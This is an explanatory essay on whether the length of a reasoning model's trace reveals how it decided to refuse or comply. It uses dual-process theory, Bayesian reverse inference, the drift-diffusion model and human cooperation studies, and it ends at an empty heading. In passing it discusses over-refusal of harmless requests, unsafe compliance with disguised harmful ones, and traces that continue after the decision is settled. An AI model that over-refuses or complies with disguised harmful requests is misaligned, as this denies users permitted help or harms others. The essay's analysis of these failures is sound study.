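# What reasoning length can and cannot reveal about a model's safety decisions

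## Reasoning traces, safety decisions and the inference from length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a line or two to many pages. When a model receives a request it ought to refuse, the trace looks like a record of how it reached its decision. Reading traces is slow and companies often withhold them, while counting their words is easy, so it is tempting to infer how the model decided from the length of its trace. A short trace would mean that the model acted on impulse, and a long one that it weighed the case or perhaps talked itself into something.

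An invented example brings out how much the shortcut assumes. Two people send a model the same request: how to get onto a neighbor's Wi-Fi network without the password. For the first person the model writes about 60 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word:

> The user wants to get onto a neighbor's Wi-Fi network without the password. That is access to someone else's network without permission. I shouldn't explain how to do it. I can say no briefly and suggest asking the neighbor for access or buying a cheap mobile data plan instead.

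It writes 1,500 for the second person. The opening is much the same. It then writes about whether the person has simply lost the password to a shared network and about what would count as permission, drafts an answer about Wi-Fi encryption in general, cuts that draft twice, and returns to the point that nobody has mentioned the neighbor's consent. The final answer is word for word the same refusal that the first person got.

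The 60 tokens contain a sufficient reason to refuse the first person, while the 1,500 may contain nothing that could have changed the decision to refuse the second. The second person may also have used a setting that makes the model write more. The token counts alone therefore don't establish that the model refused the first person by reflex and the second after thought.

### What gets counted and what gets decided

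A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes a reasoning model's sequence as the user's prompt, then the trace, enclosed in special markers, and then the final answer. Trace length is the number of tokens between the markers. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

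A chat model without a trace must decide whether to refuse or comply before the first word of its answer, since that word is already "Sorry" or "Sure". A reasoning model could decide at the transition from prompt to trace, anywhere inside the trace, or, as Yamaguchi and colleagues also allow, at the transition from trace to answer.

A model's safety decision shows only in its final answer, so researchers grade the answer and not the reasoning trace. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) had four classifier models vote on each answer. When they needed a yes-or-no label, they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three classifiers voted that it was one. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a grader that scores compliance from 0 to 1, because a model can comply but answer too vaguely to help anyone.

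Models get these decisions wrong in two ways. Unsafe compliance is carrying out a harmful request. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless one, as when a model will not explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the question contains the word "kill". Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A model that refuses everything never complies unsafely but is useless, which is why Ri and colleagues report both rates. If a model refuses more when it thinks longer, we need to know which requests it refused before concluding that it is safer.

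### Where fast and slow come from

The idea that a short reasoning trace means an impulsive decision comes from psychology. Dual-process theory divides human thinking into intuitive and reflective kinds, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized as System 1 and System 2. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, a review of the field's terminology, quotes the book's definitions, in which System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little effort and no sense of control, and System 2 gives attention to effortful mental work such as complex computation. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which the intuitive process supplies a default response and the reflective process may or may not step in to change it. Applied to a reasoning model's safety decisions, this version would suggest that the model has a first inclination to refuse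 or comply, and that a long trace is the sign that a reflective process stepped in.

Evans and Stanovich define reflective thought by its use of working memory (the small store of things a person can hold in mind at once) and its ability to reason about suppositions. They treat speed as only a typical correlate, and they list the belief that fast processing must be intuitive among the field's fallacies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports an argument by two critics of the theory, Keren and Schul, that the supposed features do not always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. The content of a response is no better a sign of deliberation than its speed. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) reviewed the evidence and found no solid support for the assumption that intuition cannot produce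 certain responses, so a refusal that looks careful could still be intuitive.

The terms have changed meaning again with language models. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that people often use Kahneman's distinction to describe how much a model reasons before answering. In that usage, "System 1" just means a short trace or none, so saying that a model refused in System 1 mode adds no information beyond the token count. The claim is informative only if it also means something else, for instance that the model would have refused whatever it had written in its trace.

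### Difficulty, timing and influence

People might hope to infer at least three things from the length of a reasoning trace: how hard the case was for the model, when the model made its decision, and whether the reasoning changed the outcome. Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others.

Difficulty is the property most plausibly linked to length. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), which proposes a way to check the token counts that companies bill for, states the link in its instructions to the estimating model: "Generally speaking, the more complex the problem is, the more tokens are required." But a trace also contains text the model did not need. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) therefore defines difficulty as the shortest stretch of reasoning from which the model already gets the right answer. By that measure, a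 model that could have answered correctly after 50 tokens faced an easy case, even if it went on for another 1,450. This definition presupposes a right answer, and borderline requests do not always have an agreed one. What is hard for a model may also differ from what looks complex to a person. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that trace length appeared to follow the complexity of maze problems when the mazes resembled those in the model's training data, but that the correlation vanished as they became less similar. In the invented Wi-Fi case, the request and the model are the same both times, so the request's difficulty cannot explain any of the 25-fold difference in length.

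The timing of a decision is harder to infer from the length of the trace. A model can decide in the first sentence of a 1,500-token trace or in the last sentence of a 60-token one. Ri and colleagues found that in four open-weight models, the outcome rarely changed after roughly the first fifth of the trace. Where that holds, most of the tokens counted come after the decision.

A reasoning trace influences a model's answer if the model would have answered differently with different reasoning, or with none. Yamaguchi and colleagues test for this, without using trace length, by having a model write several traces for one prompt and then several answers from each trace. Suppose there are two traces, one that always leads to refusal (a compliance score of 0) and one that always leads to compliance (a score of 1). The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall but zero within each trace, so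 all the variation comes from which trace the model happened to write.

Reasoning can also have a large influence on a decision made early and little on one made late. In one of the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, for a selected set of prompts, small differences in the wording of the opening sentence were often enough to determine whether the model refused. In those cases, the rest of the trace added length but did not affect the decision. The researchers also point out that a model may decide partway through its trace and still reach the same result every time.

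### Reasoning backwards from a long trace

Concluding from a long trace that the model deliberated is a reverse inference, which means reasoning from a measurement back to the process that supposedly caused it. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain imaging. Researchers would see activity in a brain area that had been active in earlier studies of reward, for example, and conclude that their own subjects found the task rewarding. Reverse inference is not deductively valid. Even if deliberation always produces a long trace, a long trace does not imply that the model deliberated, because other things also make traces long.

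A reverse inference can still carry some weight as a matter of probability, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Call a decision deliberated if the outcome was still open when the trace began and the reasoning then settled it. Suppose, with figures chosen only for the arithmetic, that 30% of a model's safety decisions are deliberated, that 80% of the deliberated ones have long traces, and that 40% of the undeliberated ones do as well. Write D for "deliberated" and L for "long trace". Then

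P(D | L) = P(L | D) × P(D) / [P(L | D) × P(D) + P(L | not D) × P(not D)]

= 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

The same calculation is easier to follow in whole numbers. Of 1,000 decisions, the model deliberates on 300, and 240 of those have long traces. Of the other 700, 280 have long traces. So 240 of the 520 long traces, or 46%, accompany deliberation. A long trace therefore raises the probability that the model deliberated from 30% to 46%, which is still below one half, even though deliberation makes a long trace twice as likely.

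That "twice" is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Raising the probability of deliberation from 30% to 90% would take a factor of 21. If deliberated decisions still had long traces 80% of the time, undeliberated ones would need to have them less than 4% of the time. A short trace is slightly stronger evidence in this example, since it lowers the probability of deliberation from 30% to 12.5%, a Bayes factor of 3 against deliberation.

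Real measurements can be just as weak. Poldrack estimated how well activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that concerned language and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not. The Bayes factor is 2.3, which would raise the probability that a task involves language from 50% to 69%.

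He adds that inferences from behavior have the same limits. The closest human analogue to trace length is response time, and Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) raise this objection to inferences from response times in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. The drift-diffusion model, a mathematical account of two-way choice, generates both fast and slow choices from a single process.

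The most important figure for interpreting trace length is the 40%, which is how often a model writes at length when it is not deliberating over its decision. This rate cannot be estimated from lengths alone, because the estimate requires an independent way to tell which decisions were deliberated, such as the resampling of answers described above.

### Why the count gets used anyway

Developers often have little information about a reasoning trace besides its length. OpenAI does not return the trace to developers, but the usage data for each response include the exact number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a more restrictive arrangement in which no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes a summary, which developers must request on newer models. The summary's length does not indicate the trace's length. However,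 Anthropic bills customers for every token of the full trace as output, so they can estimate its length by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer from the billed total.

Better measures than length tend to require more access to the model. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) calls token counts unreliable indicators of performance and proposes measuring the share of tokens whose predictions keep changing in the model's deeper layers before they settle. On reasoning benchmarks, this share tracked accuracy much better than length did. But computing it requires access to the model's internal layers, which outsiders do not have for commercial models. A researcher studying how a commercial model came to comply with a harmful request may have only the request, the answer and a token count.

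The number of reasoning tokens depends partly on the customer's choices. OpenAI offers effort settings that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max", and a higher setting generally produces more reasoning tokens. Most of Anthropic's current models can set the amount of reasoning themselves, and they may produce no trace for a simple request.

How people interpret trace length affects how they try to fix unsafe behavior. Suppose a model's unsafe compliance comes mostly after short traces. If the cause is impulse, the remedy is to make the model think longer, which fits what Ri and colleagues describe as the general belief that more deliberation should improve safety. But the traces may be short because the requests resembled familiar harmless ones, or because the customer had lowered the reasoning effort, and the model may have settled on compliance before it wrote anything. In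 that case, longer reasoning would quite possibly lead to the same answer.

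## What the drift-diffusion model says about fast and slow choices

The drift-diffusion model is psychologists' most developed tool for explaining why some human choices take longer than others. In the model, noisy evidence about two options builds up until there is enough to choose one. The model predicts both how often a person picks each option and how long the choice takes, so a researcher who uses it to explain slow choices must also make a prediction about errors.

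### From a counter to an equation

Ratcliff (1978) developed the model in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* to explain how people recognize words they have memorized. In its simplest form, he describes the process as a counter. The counter starts at some value, goes up by one for every feature of a test word that matches a word in memory, and goes down by one for every feature that does not. If the count reaches an upper limit, the comparison ends in a match, and if it falls to zero, it ends in a non-match. The order in which features are compared varies, so the same word can produce a quick match, a slow match or a mistaken non-match.

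Suppose the counter starts at 10, the limits are 0 and 20, and each step has a 55% chance of going up, which is the right direction. The standard formulas for random walks give an average of 76 steps and a wrong result 12% of the time. Better evidence makes the choice both faster and more accurate. If it raises the chance of an upward step to 60%, the average falls to 48 steps and the error rate to under 2%.

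Making the steps smaller and more frequent turns the counter into a continuous path, which is the diffusion. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, lay out its parts. The path has a drift rate, v, the average speed at which evidence accumulates toward one option. A high v means that the evidence clearly favors that option, and a v near zero means that the options are hard to tell apart. The path runs between two boundaries, one at 0 and one at a, and the person chooses when it touches either of them. The distance a is the boundary separation, which measures caution, since a larger a demands more evidence before any choice. The path begins at a starting point, z. Halfway between the boundaries is neutral, while a start closer to one boundary is a bias toward that option. In symbols, over a short time dt the evidence x changes by

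dx = v dt + dW,

where dW is random noise with mean zero and variance dt. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that the unit of evidence is arbitrary, so researchers must fix one quantity, usually the noise, before they estimate the others. The noise here has size 1, and the time units in the examples are arbitrary too.

The last part is non-decision time, which a person spends taking in the question and carrying out the response. It can make up most of the response time. Ratcliff and McKoon had 15 students watch a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and press a key to show whether the shared motion was to the left or the right. Average response times ran from about 550 milliseconds on the easiest displays to 660 on the hardest. The fitted non-decision time was 418 milliseconds, between 63% and 76% of those averages.

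### Difficulty and caution

For a neutral starting point (z = a/2) and a positive drift toward the right answer, the model has short formulas, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give in a slightly different notation:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows, so when evidence is strong, the mean time is close to a/(2v), the distance to the boundary divided by the speed.

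Take v = 1 and a = 2 as a baseline. There are two ways to slow the chooser down by the same amount:

| Case | Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Harder question | 0.25 | 2 | 0.98 | 38% |
| More caution | 1 | 2.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |

A rise in decision time from 0.76 to 0.98 could accompany either a tripling of the error rate or a fall of more than a quarter. If the length of a reasoning model's trace behaved like decision time, it would be ambiguous in the same way. A longer trace could mean that the request was harder to classify, which would be a reason to trust the answer less, or that the model required more evidence before settling, which would be a reason to trust it more.

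Caution produces the speed-accuracy trade-off. Wider boundaries give random noise more time to average out, so choices become slower and more accurate. Ratcliff and McKoon tested this by telling 14 students to be quick on some blocks of trials and accurate on others. The instruction to be accurate added between 120 and 200 milliseconds to median response times but at most six percentage points to accuracy. The researchers could fit the whole difference by changing only the boundaries, which they widened by about 40%. They fitted the differences between easy and hard displays by changing only the drift rate.

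They could separate the two causes because they had full distributions of response times as well as error rates. Response times have a long right tail, and lowering the drift rate mostly stretches it. The slow end of the distribution (the time by which 90% of responses have finished) typically moves about four times as far as the fast end (the time by which 10% have finished). Moving the boundaries shifts the slow end only about twice as far as the fast end. This difference can't be seen in an average time or a single trace.

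The speed-accuracy trade-off describes how speed and accuracy change when a chooser becomes more or less cautious. It does not imply that the slower choices within one set of data are more accurate. Ratcliff made this distinction in 1978 when he reviewed methods for studying the trade-off. Some methods use instructions or payoffs to change how much evidence people require, or force an answer by a deadline. Another sorts the response times that people happened to produce into bins and compares accuracy between bins. Ratcliff set this method aside as largely unrelated to the others. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, similarly distinguish endogenous response times, which people choose for themselves, from exogenous ones, which an experimenter constrains. A researcher who sorts a model's traces by length and finds that the long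 ones end in safer answers has endogenous data, which do not show what would happen if a developer forced every trace to be long.

### Why some errors are fast and others slow

In the simplest version of the model, with a neutral start and a single drift rate, right and wrong choices take exactly the same time on average. Every path that reaches the boundary for the right choice at time t has a mirror image, flipped about the starting point, that reaches the boundary for the wrong choice at the same time. The drift makes the original path more probable than its mirror image by a factor of exp(va), which depends only on where the path ends. At the baseline, this factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, so right choices outnumber wrong ones by 7.4 to 1 among both the quickest and the slowest choices. In this version of the model, once difficulty and caution are fixed, the speed of a choice doesn't change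 the odds that it is right.

Real data almost always contradict the equality. Ratcliff and McKoon report that errors tend to be faster than right answers when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed, and slower when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy. Early versions of the model could not explain this pattern, so later versions let the model's settings vary from one trial to the next.

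Variation in the starting point produces fast errors. Donald Laming proposed this in 1968, reasoning that people begin sampling before the stimulus appears, so noise has already moved them toward one answer. If half the trials in the baseline start at 0.6 and half at 1.4, with the right answer at 2, the first group ends in error 29% of the time and the second only 4%. Most errors therefore come from trials that start closer to the wrong boundary, and these errors are fast because the distance to that boundary is short.

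Slow errors come from variation in the drift rate, which Ratcliff had built into the model from the start because people remember some words better than others. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, illustrate it with two kinds of trial in equal numbers. On easy trials people take 400 milliseconds and are right 95% of the time. On hard trials they take 600 milliseconds and are right 80% of the time. Within each kind, right and wrong answers take equally long. But four out of five errors come from the hard trials, so the average error takes

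(0.05 × 400 + 0.20 × 600) / 0.25 = 560 milliseconds,

while the average right answer takes 491. The errors are slow only because hard questions are both slow and error-prone. Nobody in this example thought for too long.

The same person can make fast errors on easy choices and slow errors on hard ones. Ratcliff and Rouder asked three students to judge whether squares of black and white pixels were bright or dark, over 8,160 trials each. When the instructions stressed accuracy, one student, K.R., took about 450 milliseconds to answer the easiest squares correctly and 350 to 400 to answer them wrongly. On harder squares, K.R.'s correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and wrong ones took 900 to 1,000. Ratcliff and Rouder fitted both patterns with the drift-diffusion model, keeping the variability in starting point and drift the same throughout. A change from fast errors to slow ones therefore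 does not require a change from an intuitive process to a reflective one. This gives numerical support to Krajbich and colleagues' objection to inferring mental processes from response times.

### Why later choices can be less accurate

If questions differ in difficulty, hard questions make up a larger share of the slow choices than of the fast ones. In an equal mix of questions with the table's drift rates of 1 and 0.25, and a = 2 throughout, 77% of the choices made at time 0.2 are right. At time 4, only 67% are right, because nearly all the easy questions were decided much earlier. Within each drift rate, slow choices are as accurate as fast ones.

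In that example, the chooser requires the same amount of evidence however long the choice takes. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, asked whether a rational chooser should do this. They note that in the classical model, the agent knows how far apart the two options are in value and is unsure only which is better. They studied an agent who does not know the options' values and loses a constant amount of utility for each unit of time spent gathering information. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, its quick choices are more likely to be right than its slow ones. This is because a long stretch of inconclusive evidence suggests that the options are close in value, so the agent would lose little by picking the wrong one. A rational agent then settles for less evidence than it would have required at the beginning.

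The result bears on the idea that a long trace is a sign of care, because an agent can deliberate well, stop at the best possible moment every time, and still be less accurate on the choices it thought about longest. Its reason for stopping, however, depends on options that are hard to tell apart being nearly equal in value, which may not be true of safety decisions. A request can be hard to classify even when complying wrongly could do great harm. An agent that applied the same rule there would give up early on the cases that most needed settling.

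According to Krajbich, researchers still debate whether people lower their boundaries as time passes, whether growing urgency amplifies the evidence, and whether old evidence leaks away.

### One bias, two kinds of error

The model becomes more specific when the two boundaries stand for refusing and complying. Let the path end at a for a refusal and at 0 for compliance. On a harmful request the evidence favors refusing, so v is positive, and on a harmless one v is negative. The probability of refusing from any starting point z is

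P(refuse) = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va)).

With a = 2, a starting point of 0.6 instead of the neutral 1 makes a chooser somewhat biased toward complying. A bias of this size is realistic for people. When Ratcliff and McKoon made one direction of motion three times as common as the other, the students' fitted starting point moved to about a third of the way from the more frequent answer's boundary to the other boundary.

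For a harmful request with v = 1, the formula gives a 71% chance of refusal, so unsafe compliance happens 29% of the time. For a harmless request with v = −1, over-refusal happens 4% of the time. Without the bias, both error rates would be 12%. By another standard result for diffusions, the mean time to refuse is (a coth(va) − z coth(vz)) / v, where coth is 1 divided by tanh. Replacing z with a − z gives the mean time to comply.

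| Request | Answer | Share of attempts | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal (right) | 71% | 0.96 |
| Harmful | Compliance (unsafe) | 29% | 0.49 |
| Harmless | Compliance (right) | 96% | 0.49 |
| Harmless | Refusal (over-refusal) | 4% | 0.96 |

A refusal has a decision time of 0.96 and a compliance 0.49, whether or not the choice is correct. Errors on harmful requests are compliances, so they are fast and look like impulsiveness, while errors on harmless requests are refusals, so they are slow and look like overthinking. Both patterns come from the same chooser, with the same bias and the same way of deciding.

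Pooling harmful and harmless requests can also mislead. If half of the requests are harmful, errors take 0.55 on average and right answers 0.69, so errors look hasty. If only 5% are harmful, which is probably closer to ordinary use, most errors are over-refusals, and errors average 0.84 while right answers average 0.51. The difference reverses because the mix of requests changed, even though the chooser stayed the same. A comparison of trace lengths between right and wrong safety decisions therefore needs to keep harmful and harmless requests separate.

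Whether more caution would help depends on where the errors come from. Doubling the boundary separation to 4, with the starting point still 30% of the way up, cuts unsafe compliance from 29% to 9% because the extra evidence overcomes the bad start. But if the start is neutral and someone has disguised a harmful request so well that the evidence, on average, favors complying (v = −0.25), the chooser complies 62% of the time at a = 2 and 73% of the time at a = 4, where it also takes nearly four times as long. More caution makes it slower and more often wrong because it is accumulating evidence that points the wrong way. This is about the closest the model comes to describing someone talking themselves into a bad decision. Relatedly, in Ratcliff's theory, accuracy levels off however long people take, because the quality of the evidence varies between items.

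### Which assumptions carry over to a trace

All of this applies to reasoning models only if something in a trace behaves like accumulating evidence. A few of the drift-diffusion model's assumptions fit reasonably well. Refusing or complying is roughly a two-way choice, although a partial or deliberately vague answer falls in between, and Krajbich notes that researchers understand the drift-diffusion model much less well with more than two options. Language models usually pick each token at random from weighted candidates, so repeated attempts at one request give different traces and sometimes different decisions, which fits the assumption of noise. A consideration the language model has written down can also keep affecting its decision.

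The drift-diffusion model also predicts that choices take longer as the odds approach 50–50, and there is some evidence of a similar pattern in traces. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), which studies questions where people judge how likely something is, reports that Google's Gemini 3 wrote longer traces on the questions that people disagreed about more, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation between trace length and how long people took was much weaker, at most 0.25 for any model tested. The link between disagreement and trace length fits evidence accumulation, but it also fits any other account in which contested questions give a model more to write about.

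Other assumptions of the drift-diffusion model fit a language model's reasoning badly. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, lists four assumptions the drift-diffusion model makes: information accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant over time, and responses are fast. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and say it should not be used for multi-stage processes such as reasoning tasks. Researchers have since applied it more widely, including to choices about whether to cooperate, but those are still single choices with no written working. Ratcliff and Rouder suspected that much longer decisions consist of several attempts, where a person fails to decide or lacks confidence and then tries again, perhaps with different information or a different standard. A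 language model that drafts an answer, deletes it and drafts another looks more like this than like one steady drift.

The assumption of a constant drift rate is also doubtful. It implies that equal stretches of time contribute equally, on average, to the decision. But Ri and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues observed decisions settling early, which suggests that a few opening tokens can affect the outcome far more than the hundreds that follow.

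The noise in the drift-diffusion model must also be independent from moment to moment, because the benefit of waiting comes from averaging independent samples. Reasoning traces, however, often repeat themselves. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined what DeepSeek-R1 wrote about sentences that people find hard to process and about plain control versions of them. Even the control prompts mostly produced traces of around 1,000 tokens, with a second cluster near 3,000, and the model often went back and forth between answers in the same phrases. Repeating an earlier sentence makes a trace longer, but it is hard to see how it could add evidence.

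### The end of a trace is a separate event

In the drift-diffusion model, a person responds when the path reaches a boundary, so the response time is the time it took to choose plus non-decision time. A reasoning trace ends when the model generates a closing token, and nothing in that mechanism ties the token to the moment the decision was settled. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a finding that tokens beyond a certain "Reasoning Horizon" have less and less causal influence, so a model can keep writing after its text has stopped mattering much. In drift-diffusion terms, all of that later text is non-decision time. For the students watching dots, non-decision time was large but fairly stable, so a change in total time still mostly reflected the choice, but nobody has shown that it is stable for reasoning traces.

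*Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes trace length as the waiting time until the model first generates the closing token. At each step the model generates either that token or a different one, so a trace of n tokens consists of n − 1 steps without the closing token followed by one step with it.

A deliberately crude version shows how much variation this alone can create. Suppose the closing token has a 1 in 500 probability at every step, regardless of the request and of anything the model has written. The average trace is then 500 tokens long, but about 11% of traces have 60 tokens or fewer, and about 5% have more than 1,500. This process involves no decision, yet it could produce both Wi-Fi traces, despite their 25-fold difference in length. The lengths would also have a long right tail, as response times do, so a skewed distribution of trace lengths doesn't support the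 idea that a model accumulates evidence up to a boundary.

The probability that a real model ends its reasoning at a given point depends on the prompt and the text so far. Yang and colleagues argue that length is predictable from the question. They trained a network with only 82,000 parameters on 200 traces to estimate, from a model's internal states, what fraction of the trace remained. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its errors in predicting length were less than half those of the baseline method. The researchers could also make traces longer or shorter by adjusting the internal states that the network read. These models' internal states therefore carry information about how much text remains. This is different from information about which answer is winning, and a drift-diffusion boundary would require the two to coincide.

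Yang and colleagues attribute the stopping behavior to training, which they describe as a balance between rewards that favor long reasoning and a penalty for differing too much from an earlier model that wrote less. If they are right, a trace can be long because training rewarded length on similar questions, even when the particular case didn't need long reasoning.

A cap on the number of reasoning tokens also breaks the link. It corresponds to what Bogacz and colleagues call the interrogation paradigm, in which the experimenter decides when the answer is due and the chooser reports whichever option is ahead. The boundaries then have no effect, and the error rate at time T is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −v√T. With v = 1 and T = 0.76, the baseline's average time, the error rate is 19% instead of 12%. Reaching 12% would take until T = 1.39. A chooser who can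 stop early on clear cases and continue on unclear ones makes fewer errors in the same average time. When a trace ends at a cap, the cap determines its length, so the length isn't evidence of the model's own caution.

### Attempts to model trace lengths

There seems to be no published fit of the drift-diffusion model to reasoning traces. The closest statistical model is one by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, who borrowed a framework that educational testers use for students' answers and response times. They ran more than 80 open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and modeled accuracy and trace length together. If T is the length of model i's trace on problem j, their equation for length is

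log T = ω − φτ + noise,

where ω is how much reasoning the problem tends to draw out, τ is the model's general "speed", and φ is how strongly length on that problem responds to speed. A separate equation gives the chance of a correct answer from the model's ability, and a single correlation links ability to speed. Abler models turned out to be slower, meaning that they wrote longer traces.

Wide boundaries would produce that combination of slowness and accuracy in the drift-diffusion model, but Xu and colleagues' model has no boundaries. They chose their framework partly because it does not assume any particular cognitive mechanism. A language model's τ could be low because the model is cautious, because it repeats itself or because its developers rewarded long answers. The cause doesn't matter for ranking models, which was Xu and colleagues' aim, but it matters a great deal for working out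 how a model reached one safety decision.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, takes an approach closer to the drift-diffusion model. The study starts by distinguishing the state of the evidence from the rule for stopping, and uses regressions to compare the lengths of successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Its data would not have supported a diffusion fit. The drift-diffusion model describes the spread of times over repeated attempts, but the data contain only one attempt per model on each problem, nominally produced by always taking the most probable next token.

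Fitting the drift-diffusion model properly would require many attempts at the same request, sampled with randomness, on requests that the language model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. It would also require an independent estimate of where in each trace the decision was made, so that later text did not count as decision time. The hard part would be showing, as Ratcliff and McKoon's experiments did, that each manipulation mainly changes the parameter it should. Making a request more ambiguous should lower the drift rate and leave the boundaries alone. A higher effort setting should widen the boundaries, and telling the language model that most users are malicious should move the starting point toward refusal. Bogacz and colleagues warn, however, that a change meant to alter difficulty may shift the boundaries instead. If a higher effort setting only added text after the decision,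 the fitted boundaries would not move, however much longer the traces became.

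## Observed response times in human cooperation

The drift-diffusion model gives several reasons not to infer what kind of thinking someone used from how long they took to respond. Many economists and psychologists made this inference when they studied whether people help strangers on impulse or after reflection. They checked whether people were faster when they chose to help or when they chose not to.

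The usual test of cooperation is the public goods game. In the version that Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) used in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, four anonymous players each receive 40 units of money and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player, including the giver. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 80. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends with 100. Contributing is the cooperative choice, but a player always earns more by keeping the money.

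Rand and colleagues recorded how long people took when they could decide at their own pace, and found that people who decided faster contributed more. They took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection makes people more selfish. They then ran experiments that hurried people or slowed them down.

*Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* also reports this correlation. In an overall analysis of three experiments, a tenfold increase in decision time, from about 3 to 32 seconds, went with a fall in contributions of 19% or 55%, depending on the statistical method. The pattern varied with how much people already valued other people's gains. In an experiment described in *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas*, however, faster people made more selfish choices. They were playing a dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money and the other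 has no say. If speed is a sign of intuition, people's intuitive choice was generous in some experiments and selfish in others.

### Ale, bourbon and strength of preference

Krajbich and colleagues explain the contradiction by strength of preference. People decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two seem nearly equal to them, whichever they choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a stronger preference corresponds to a drift rate further from zero.

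Their example is an experiment on whether people intuitively favor ale or bourbon. On each trial the participant chooses between one ale and one bourbon, and the experimenter has picked the bottles. Suppose, with invented times, that a choice takes one second when the preference is strong and two when it is weak. The first experimenter stocks good ales and cheap bourbons. Out of 100 choices, people pick the ale 80 times, 60 of them with a strong preference, and the bourbon 20 times, only 5 of them with a strong preference. Ale choices then average 1.25 seconds and bourbon choices 1.75, and the experimenter concludes that people like ale by instinct. A second experimenter, with cheap ales and good bourbons, gets the reverse result from the same people. Neither result is evidence about intuition, because a single process of comparing drinks could produce both. (A researcher who tests a language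 model's refusals also has to pick the requests.)

To show this with real data, Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr analyzed a dictator game in which 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish division and one that gave the dictator less and the receiver more. Selfish choices typically took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100 (p = 0.04). By the usual reasoning, selfishness would be the intuitive response. But the participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, which suggests that the experiment contained more choices where selfishness was the easy option.

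The researchers used each dictator's choices to estimate how much they valued the receiver's money, with separate weights for when they were ahead of the receiver and when they were behind. Suppose a dictator values a franc for the receiver at 30% of a franc for themselves, so a 10-franc gain for the receiver is worth 3 francs to them. Giving up 1 franc for that gain is an easy choice, and so is refusing to give up 8. If the gain costs them 3 francs, the two options are equally good to them, and they should choose slowly whichever option they pick.

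Once Krajbich and colleagues controlled for the difference in value between the options, they found no significant difference in speed between selfish and generous choices (p = 0.38). Individual differences also fit this explanation. The more often someone chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones (a correlation of 0.6), and people who chose each option about half the time showed almost no gap. With 25 participants, the study could have missed a small real difference, but the original gap can be explained without a selfish instinct.

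The same thing happened with choices between money now and money later, where some researchers have proposed that an impulsive process competes with a patient one. In an existing data set, 41 people had chosen 216 times between $25 immediately and an equal or larger sum after a delay. The offers were well balanced, with people taking the immediate money 53% of the time, and immediate choices were not significantly faster than delayed ones (1,169 milliseconds against 1,229). Krajbich and his co-authors then kept only 140 of the 216 choices, so that the immediate money was usually the more attractive option. Immediate choices were now significantly faster (1,152 milliseconds against 1,257), which could be mistaken for evidence of an impulsive process.

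They measured strength of preference here with hyperbolic discounting, a standard formula in which x dollars after t days are worth x / (1 + kt), where k is the person's impatience. To someone with k = 0.01, $40 in 60 days is worth 40 / 1.6 = $25, the same as the immediate offer, so that person should choose slowly. Controlling for the difference in value again removed the gap (p = 0.81).

### Changing the payoff

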